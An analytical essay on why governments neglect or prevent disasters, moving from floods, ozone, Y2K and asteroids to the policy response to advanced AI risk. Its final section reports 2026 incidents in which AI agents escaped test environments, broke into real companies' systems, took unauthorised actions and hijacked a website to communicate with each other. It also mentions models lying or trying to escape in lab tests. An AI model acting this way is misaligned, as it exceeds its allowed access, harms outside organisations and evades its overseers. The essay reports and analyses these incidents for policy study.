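A free press can report that a town has no flood shelter, but a corrupt ministry may still not build one. Ahlbom and Povitkina give much the same explanation, that democracy creates the demand for protection and competent institutions supply it.

The evidence that democracy does harm in badly run countries is thin, since only about 8% of the sample scores below 3. Bangladesh, which the paper uses to mark that level, is a success story in *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The research it describes, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, found that democracy, good institutions and peace all predicted less harm to people from floods between 2000 and 2018. The outbreak of war made an especially large difference to deaths.

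All these studies share the weakness that countries differ in many ways nobody has measured. Seeing a country's losses fall after it became more democratic would be more convincing. Ahlbom and Povitkina looked for this and found no clear effect. They point out that democracy changes slowly and that shelters outlast the governments that build them, so the test may be too weak. Their measure of democracy also includes equal access to healthcare and the share of spending on public goods, which could reduce the harm from disasters under any kind of government. Their main sample leaves out several well-run autocracies, such as Singapore, for lack of data.

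The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that democracies are generally worse at preventing disasters. Autocratic governments are just as tempted to neglect prevention, and they have more power to hide the results. When badly built schools collapsed in China's 2008 Sichuan earthquake, killing thousands of children, Chinese news outlets focused on heroic rescuers and said little about the failure to enforce building codes.

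Bussell suggests that some governments of both kinds prepare because people who have lived through a badly handled disaster can tell whether the next one goes better, which gives rulers who fear losing power a reason to prepare. A cyclone killed about 10,000 people in the Indian state of Odisha in 1999. When a similar one approached in 2013, officials easily evacuated the places hit in 1999, but in other places they had to move some people by force. Fewer than 50 people died. But this incentive depends on an earlier disaster, and there was none in the three cases below.

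### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers spent a decade lobbying against wider limits, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

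Meanwhile the UN Environment Programme had been bringing governments together. In March 1985 they signed a convention that committed them to research and further talks but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Newspapers could print a satellite picture of this "hole", and public concern jumped. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

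The ozone hole was probably only part of the reason for the Montreal Protocol, though it often gets the credit. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had left it aside for that reason. Industry's change of position mattered at least as much. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it supported international limits, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A worldwide limit would also stop foreign competitors from selling cheap CFCs while American companies faced rules at home.

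The American government had an unusually strong case for acting. Its environmental agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion over the following century, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. President Reagan disliked regulation, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, found the science convincing, and the administration pressed for a strong agreement.

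The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer. But the treaty let governments tighten them as evidence improved, so they did not have to agree on the whole cost at the start, when they were least sure of the danger. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, had a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every country eventually joined, and the world has since phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers.

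### The year-2000 computer fault

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might then have miscalculated interest, or a factory's computer might have stopped. The consulting company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, far more than the cost of any pandemic programme discussed so far.

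Governments and companies paid for year 2000 computer repairs partly because the deadline was certain and most of the officials and executives responsible expected to still be in their jobs when it came. Engineers could also show their managers the fault by setting a test computer's clock forward. Companies were mostly protecting their own business, so they got most of the benefit of their spending.

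Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some American spy satellites stopped sending usable information for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 received incorrect Down's syndrome test results. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

A quiet New Year was almost no evidence that the repairs had been unnecessary. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause serious disruption, and a 95% chance that repairs would prevent it. After a quiet New Year, they should lower the 50% only to about 49%, because repaired computers would probably have worked whether or not unrepaired ones were dangerous. A quiet New Year in a country that did little is more informative. If the country's few repairs had only a 20% chance of preventing disruption, the 50% should fall to about 17%.

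The sceptics' better argument was therefore that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less and also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on old computers and used software that foreign companies had already repaired.

Both sides are probably right about different repairs. Engineers found real faults in the systems that ran banks, pensions and telephone networks, where a failure could have spread before anyone fixed it. Checking every office computer and lift was much harder to justify. The spending totals don't separate the two kinds of work, and few organisations had any reason to separate them afterwards.

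### Searching for asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cause a worldwide catastrophe, but none has hit the Earth in recorded history. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. Members of Congress asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous objects. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011, and none of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

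For most of that time the search cost about $4 million a year. Suppose an asteroid large enough to kill 1.5 billion people strikes once in a million years, an average of 1,500 deaths a year. If the search finds 90% of such asteroids, and early warning gives a one-in-ten chance of preventing an impact, the search saves an average of 135 lives a year for about $30,000 each. The calculation depends heavily on guesses, but the search would still be a bargain if it saved a tenth as many lives.

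NASA has done less well with smaller asteroids, which strike more often and could destroy a city or a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not provide enough money for the telescopes. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. In February 2013 a much smaller asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. The search budget doubled the next year, to about $40 million. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit, which showed that early warning could be useful.

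### What the successes have in common

In each case, something made the danger vivid or urgent before it killed anyone: a picture of the ozone hole, a fixed deadline, or a comet hitting another planet. Experts could describe a remedy in advance, and officials could measure progress. No powerful group stood to lose much. Astronomers wanted the search, companies were protecting themselves from the computer fault, and the main CFC producer expected to sell the substitutes.

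Climate change suggests that the last condition matters. Governments had similar scientific warnings and help from the same UN agency, and in 1992 they signed a climate convention that borrowed from the ozone agreements. But coal and oil had no cheap substitute, their producers had far more to lose, and emissions kept rising.

However, these features are not enough by themselves. The American government did not replace the masks it had sent out in 2009, although they were cheap, experts knew exactly what to buy and no industry opposed the purchase. Anyone who studied only the ozone layer, the computer fault and the asteroid search might wrongly conclude that governments are almost sure to adopt a cheap, well-understood remedy.

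The list of successes is probably also too short, because a danger that officials remove early usually leaves nothing to report. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. She became famous only because the drug injured thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it.

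## How far the pattern carries over to advanced AI

In the three cases where governments acted in time, experts could describe a remedy in advance and no powerful group stood to lose much. Neither is clearly true of advanced AI. Some of the reasons governments neglect floods and pandemics apply more strongly to AI, others apply less well, and AI has a few problems of its own.

### The familiar obstacles

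The benefits of preventing an AI disaster are even harder to see than those of a levee. People who live by a river know that it floods, and they can look at the levee. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and much of the work to prevent one consists of tests and software changes inside companies. The danger can also seem vague. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone, had not named a project to shut down, an occasion when company leaders ignored warning signs, or a law to pass. Voters can reasonably ask for such details, but a danger can be real before anyone knows which project will cause it.

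Smaller accidents might make prevention more visible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects "normal AI accidents" to become common as companies connect autonomous AI systems to complicated networks. The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee. If such accidents are frequent, voters can see which governments handle them well, as they can in places with frequent hurricanes. But a government that copes well with small accidents may still be unprepared for a catastrophe.

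The costs of prevention would fall mainly on a few companies, as the costs of aviation security fell on airlines. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that without enforcement, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. AI companies may have more to lose than the airlines did, because a security rule slowed every American airline at once, while a company that holds back a model on its own may lose customers to a competitor. AI companies also have no obvious equivalent to the CFC substitutes that DuPont could sell.

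Experts also disagree about AI far more than they do about floods. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an essay in The New York Times, reports that Yann LeCun, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, considers discussions of such risk ridiculous. It also notes that physicists agreed within months of discovering nuclear fission that it could make a bomb, and that experts agree pandemics and asteroid strikes are possible.

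In the economic model of disagreement described earlier, people want less public prevention mainly because they can insure themselves privately. That reason doesn't apply to the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect insurance after human extinction. But disagreement can also block action more directly, because by the expected-value test, someone who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to pay a thousand times as much to remove it as someone who puts it at 0.01%.

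Attention to AI may not fade as attention to floods does. A flood ends, whereas people use AI every day and companies keep releasing new models. But constant exposure can also get people used to things that would once have alarmed them. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests. Around 2010, some people expected such behaviour to make the world take notice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". The tests were artificial, so people had some reason to stay calm, but their reaction also resembles that of participants in the near-miss experiments, who treated a lucky escape much like a success.

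### How a risk register can leave out AI

Official procedures can screen out a new danger before any minister considers it. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the time limit has since changed. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register sets a limit of five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years only for malicious acts such as terrorism.

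A minimum likelihood excludes unlikely disasters however bad they would be. Something with a 1-in-150,000 chance each year of killing all 69 million people in Britain would kill an average of 460 people a year, but it would fall below the minimum. A short time limit can exclude dangers until it is too late to prepare for them. Officials looking five years ahead will not assess a danger that is seven years away, even if preparing for it takes six.

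The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) criticised this approach. It found a bias against unlikely but very harmful events, and a "traditional disincentive" to spend on disasters that might not happen. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member who had joined the committee partly because of AI said that Britain had rarely thought about risk more than two years ahead.

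AI is also missing from the main list because officials class it as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that usually develops slowly, rather than an "acute" one, which may need an emergency response. The UK government dropped chronic risks from the 2023 register and later assessed 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control.

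Defence Online (2026) reports that the register published in July 2026 has seven new risks, and that the government's announcement mentioned AI as making cyberattacks more common and sophisticated. Officials have considered loss of control, but they have placed it mainly among problems that governments address through gradual policy changes, rather than emergencies that responders prepare for.

### What earlier hazards did not involve

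A country that slows its AI work may lose money, military strength or influence to one that does not, whereas the Netherlands can raise a dyke without giving another country an advantage.

AI can also change faster than the law. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but oil tankers hardly changed in that time. Jones notes that in 2024 an OpenAI model scored 78% on a test of PhD-level science questions, and that its successor scored 87.7% a few months later. Human specialists score about 70%. A law based on what AI can do when legislators start drafting may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

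The cause of an AI disaster could be much less clear than that of an oil spill, where the leaking ship is easy to identify. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers whether various AI incidents would work as warning shots, meaning incidents short of catastrophe that show a larger danger to come. One is a pandemic caused by a virus that somebody designed with AI's help. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a designed virus might contain no sign that AI was used. The company whose model was used might have deleted the conversation or might prefer to hide it, and a careful attacker could divide the work among several models.

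Even when people agree that AI caused a disaster, they may respond by wanting more AI. After an AI-designed pandemic, they might want AI to develop vaccines faster, and after a cyberattack, they might want it to defend their networks. Those responses could be sensible, but they would do little to prevent people from losing control of more capable systems.

Some feared outcomes would also leave nobody to learn from them. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to trace a failure to its source in this way. They also think a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would leave no survivors. They don't expect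 warnings in proportion to the danger either, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

This argument depends on AI going quickly from too weak to do great harm to too strong to stop. If the change is slower, serious accidents that people survive will probably come first. Governments can also act against a threat that would leave no survivors, as NASA did when it searched for large asteroids. That was easier because astronomers agreed about the threat and nobody makes money from leaving asteroids undiscovered.

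### What prevention might be worth

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses COVID-19 as a starting point for estimating what society should pay to reduce AI risk. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about 13% of GDP (4 ÷ 0.3). Jones claims only that people have accepted large costs to avoid deaths, not that 4% was the right amount.

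A more standard method gives a higher figure. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so this equals about 6% of GDP a year for 20 years, or 12% for ten. The calculation counts only people alive today, but it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

To allow for less effective spending, Jones uses this formula:

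*share of GDP spent on prevention* / *share consumed* = *effectiveness* × *risk* × *value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk, the result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

In Jones's full model, humanity faces a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of cases.

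However, spending 15.8% fails the expected-value test, because it would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, and a fall of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of death is worth only about $33,000. The model's units seem inconsistent, with spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income. This makes prevention look about ten times as valuable as it should. The 1.8% figure has the same problem if the spending continues for ten years.

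The table applies break-even analysis instead, using Jones's own figures for income, the value of life and effectiveness.

| Yearly spending for ten years | Total cost per person | Fall in risk needed to break even | Fall in risk on Jones's main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | $850 | 0.0085 points | 0.0035 points |
| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 0.033 points |
| 15.8% of GDP | $134,000 | 1.34 points | 0.33 points |

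None of these budgets breaks even on Jones's main assumptions, and the largest would have to remove more risk than exists to do so. But nobody knows how effective the spending would be. A budget of 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, would pay for itself if it removed about a twelfth of a 1% risk. If the risk is 5%, as in the survey of researchers, removing a sixtieth of it would be enough. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). That may well be true, but it depends on finding projects that work at least two or three times as well as the model assumes.

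Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without counting future generations. They warn that giving overwhelming weight to future people would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not adopt as policy.

### When spending little would be right

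People who think the risk is tiny can reasonably oppose a large budget. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend is zero even in Jones's model, and correcting the units would make zero the best amount at higher risks too. Spending little on a large risk can also be right if nobody knows how to reduce it.

Delaying advanced AI also delays its benefits. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

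Suppose advanced AI would halve the number of deaths in the world, which is now about 60 million a year. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths. A 0.37% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people would cause the same number of deaths on average. If we count only the lives of people alive today, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points to be worthwhile.

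A commentary on Jones's 2024 paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends its analysis to allow for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Both additions make it harder to justify high risk. But someone who expects large medical benefits soon, and doubts that waiting would make AI much safer, can oppose a pause without neglecting prevention. This objection is weaker against safety measures that would not delay useful AI.

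### Whether a higher risk could weaken prevention

Jones treats a higher risk as a reason to spend more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that it could instead lead people to spend less, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future. In the paper's model, humanity faces a constant annual chance of extinction, *M*, and each person faces a constant annual chance, *m*, of dying from other causes. These two risks are the only reasons people prefer the present to the future.

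A selfish person in this model values a benefit next year at (1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*) of its value today, because they may not live to enjoy it. People who care as much about their descendants as about themselves use 1 − *M* if the population is stable, because births make up for ordinary deaths (*m*) but not for extinction (*M*). For them, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if *M* is 0.1%, but only 61% if *M* is 1%. A higher *M* therefore gives people less reason to pay for anything that takes decades to work, including slow research on preventing extinction.

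The result depends on the danger lasting forever. If the risk of extinction is 1% every year, humanity will last about another century on average, so preventing extinction this year gains only about that much time. If the danger comes only once, as in Jones's model, surviving it gains a much longer future, and a larger danger makes prevention more valuable. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, which covers most serious proposals for prevention.

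The effect may be small in practice, too. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Another 1% would hardly matter to people that impatient. Growiec and Prettner did not test whether people who learn about extinction risk become less patient.

### Why a shared disaster might not slow a race

Even patient governments and companies might deploy advanced AI despite the risk if they expected a rival to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all human intellectual work. The winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster would hurt both equally.

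*leader's payoff* = *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

*follower's payoff* = −(1 − *π*) × *D*

Here *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* is the prize, *D* is each side's loss in a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deployment. The expected loss from disaster appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following.

Suppose the prize is $10 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe.

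| Each side's loss in a disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 trillion | −$21 trillion | −$25 trillion | $4 trillion |
| $500 trillion | −$246 trillion | −$250 trillion | $4 trillion |

Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, the region runs from $2 trillion to $52 trillion if the loss is $50 trillion, and from $2 trillion to $502 trillion if the loss is $500 trillion. A nuclear standoff is different because a side that does not attack first can expect to survive, so the worse the war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

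A competitor that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the advantage of leading rises from $4 trillion to $10 trillion with the smaller disaster, and to $55 trillion with the larger one. Jones told Gilson that AI companies reason much like this.

Tan's result depends mainly on assuming that somebody will deploy anyway. If one side's restraint would persuade the other to stop, each would compare a $21 trillion loss with no loss, and both would wait. Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can last if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. They modeled the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way.

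The winner of an AI race may not get all the benefits, either. Jackson argues that the benefits of AI will build up over years, so a country that adopts it later but has fewer accidents could overtake the leader. The larger the follower's share of the benefits, the less reason countries have to race, and they have no reason to race if the benefits are split equally.

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable or requiring them to share the prize. But it could also convince developers that their own systems are likely to fail. If they lowered their estimate of the chance of safe deployment from 50% to 10%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $2 trillion to $10 trillion.

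### Whether politicians would act to save themselves

The computer scientist David Krueger thinks floods and pandemics are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for those disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not clearly at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. Krueger argues that if they understood this, they would take the risk as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, without needing to see a disaster first. He points out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

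The nuclear comparison also weakens his argument. Governments that understood the danger built the weapons anyway, partly because they feared that an enemy would build them first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Leaders who fear for their lives may still join a race if they think holding back would not stop it.

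Personal danger is also a strong motive only if a politician thinks the risk is high. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.1% a year, roughly a tenth of a 60-year-old man's ordinary chance of dying in a given year. A politician is far more likely to lose the next election. Most ministers are old enough to be in more danger from a pandemic than the average voter, but this did not persuade them to prepare for one.

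Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger believes extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. A politician who expected a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would put their own risk of dying from it at about 7% a year, several times a 60-year-old's ordinary risk of death. They would have good reason to act before any disaster if they also believed that a law or an agreement with rivals could lower the risk.

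## What AI incidents have done to policy so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months about 100 million people were using it, and governments began to treat AI as urgent even though the chatbot had not caused an accident. Harms came later, and in 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. We can therefore compare what governments did before the harms with what they did afterwards.

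### What ChatGPT set off

ChatGPT's release worked much like Birkland's focusing events, because officials and the public learned at the same time what the technology could do. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. Companies also reacted. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023.

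In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

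Official interest in safety then fell, much as Downs would have predicted. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and both later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. But the institutes survived, and the British one later reported one of the main incidents of 2026.

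The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and lending. National governments had started to discuss general-purpose systems in 2022, but these became the main dispute only after ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of such systems. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, arguing that binding rules would hold back European companies. The final text, agreed that December, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. ChatGPT probably made these duties stricter, but Europe would have had an AI law without it.

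In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Technical standards were late, and dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause. The proposal left the rules for the most capable models largely unchanged.

### Laws before and after harm

The table separates measures against harms that had already happened from measures against harms that legislators only feared.

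| Measure | Outcome | Had the harm happened? | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | Mostly not | It would hold back European companies |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | No | It would drive away developers, and belonged in Congress |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No | States would end up with conflicting rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | No | The same |
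| Federal ruling against AI voices in unsolicited calls | February 2024 | Yes, a fake call imitating Biden | Little opposition |
| Federal Take It Down Act | Signed May 2025 | Yes, fake sexual images of real people | People could use it to remove lawful speech |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Signed October 2025 | Yes, suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots | Some child-safety groups thought it too weak |

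The measures that followed harm were narrow, and two of them met little resistance. Federal regulators ruled against AI voices in robocalls 18 days after New Hampshire voters received the fake Biden call. They could act that fast because they had opened an inquiry two months earlier and only had to apply a 1991 law. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. None of these measures addresses the dangers people fear from advanced AI, such as losing control of it.

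Legislators who wanted to prevent catastrophes had a harder time. California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan against mass casualties, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could push talent out of the state. Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify feared liability for what other people did with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

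Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

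New York followed the same course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. So governments do sometimes act on AI before a disaster, but the American laws passed in advance mostly require companies to disclose information.

Industry also tried to block state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China, which is a reasonable concern if no national law replaces them. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That August, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had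 sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group, so the industry is less united than the airlines were in the 1990s.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar explains in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

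In each of the three incidents, Anthropic had asked Claude to find a piece of hidden information by breaking into another machine on what was supposed to be a simulated network. The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Someone had misconfigured it, so Claude could reach the real internet, and it got into three organisations' systems.

*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models did much the same in May, entering three companies' servers during a test by the same contractor, though they reportedly took no information. Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing.

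According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the British institute, by contrast, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In September the public also learned that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

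As far as anyone has reported, these incidents killed nobody and did little lasting damage. Like the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, they were easy to dismiss. Kerns thought the details of Google's case pointed to human error. McKerchar called the Hugging Face break-in more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* records one analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI three break-ins to one.

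The sceptics are right that researchers had asked the models to hack something, in most cases with the usual safeguards switched off. Six of the break-ins came from one contractor's tests, so they are not independent signs of danger. But a misconfigured network explains only how the models reached real companies, not why they failed to stop once there. Anthropic has acknowledged that it wants models to recognise a real target and stop without prompting, and that most of its models in these cases did not.

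### Which steps the incidents caused

Companies and the British institute made at least six such disclosures in about eight weeks, from late July to mid-September. Any law or announcement in that period was therefore bound to come soon after one of them, whether or not they were connected. Better evidence of a connection would be a statement by the people who acted that the incident prompted them, or a measure that addresses the incident and that nobody had proposed before.

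| Step in 2026 | Evidence that an incident caused it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of its records | It followed OpenAI's disclosure and looked for the same problem | Little |
| "Kill switch" bill in the House | Presented as a response to the Hugging Face break-in | California's legislature had passed a similar rule in 2024 |
| Senate investigation of OpenAI | It concerns the break-in itself | None |
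| California's audit laws | Only the timing | Legislators introduced both in early 2025 |
| Senate talks on a safety bill | Sources cite a researcher's resignation | That was a warning, not an AI incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only the timing | Campaigners had called for a ban in 2025 |
| White House accord with AI companies | It was meant to calm public fears | Companies already did some of what it asks |
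| US-China channel for AI incidents | Its purpose fits | The two governments had held AI talks since 2024 |
| Paris Call | It promises shared alerts about serious incidents | France had hosted a summit in 2025 |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Only the timing | He had backed an international AI agency in 2023 |

The clearest effects were inside the companies. Anthropic hired METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, and gave it wide access to Anthropic's records and staff. In October Anthropic found that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both steps were direct responses to what went wrong. OpenAI halted the release of a new model in late September over safety concerns, but it decided this after testing the model, so the break-ins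 may have had little to do with it.

The first result in Congress was a bill, unveiled within days, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI, calling its conduct "reckless" and asking 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in.

The most serious attempt at a law was the talks between Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people close to the talks who said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction. If they were right, his warning did more to start the negotiations than a series of break-ins did, although the break-ins may have made senators more willing to believe him.

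The draft Senate bill was stronger than anything a state had enacted. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also have let the government stop a release and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

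On 10 September the bill seemed likely to appear within a week. Nineteen days later, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and their committee would not act before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection also blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

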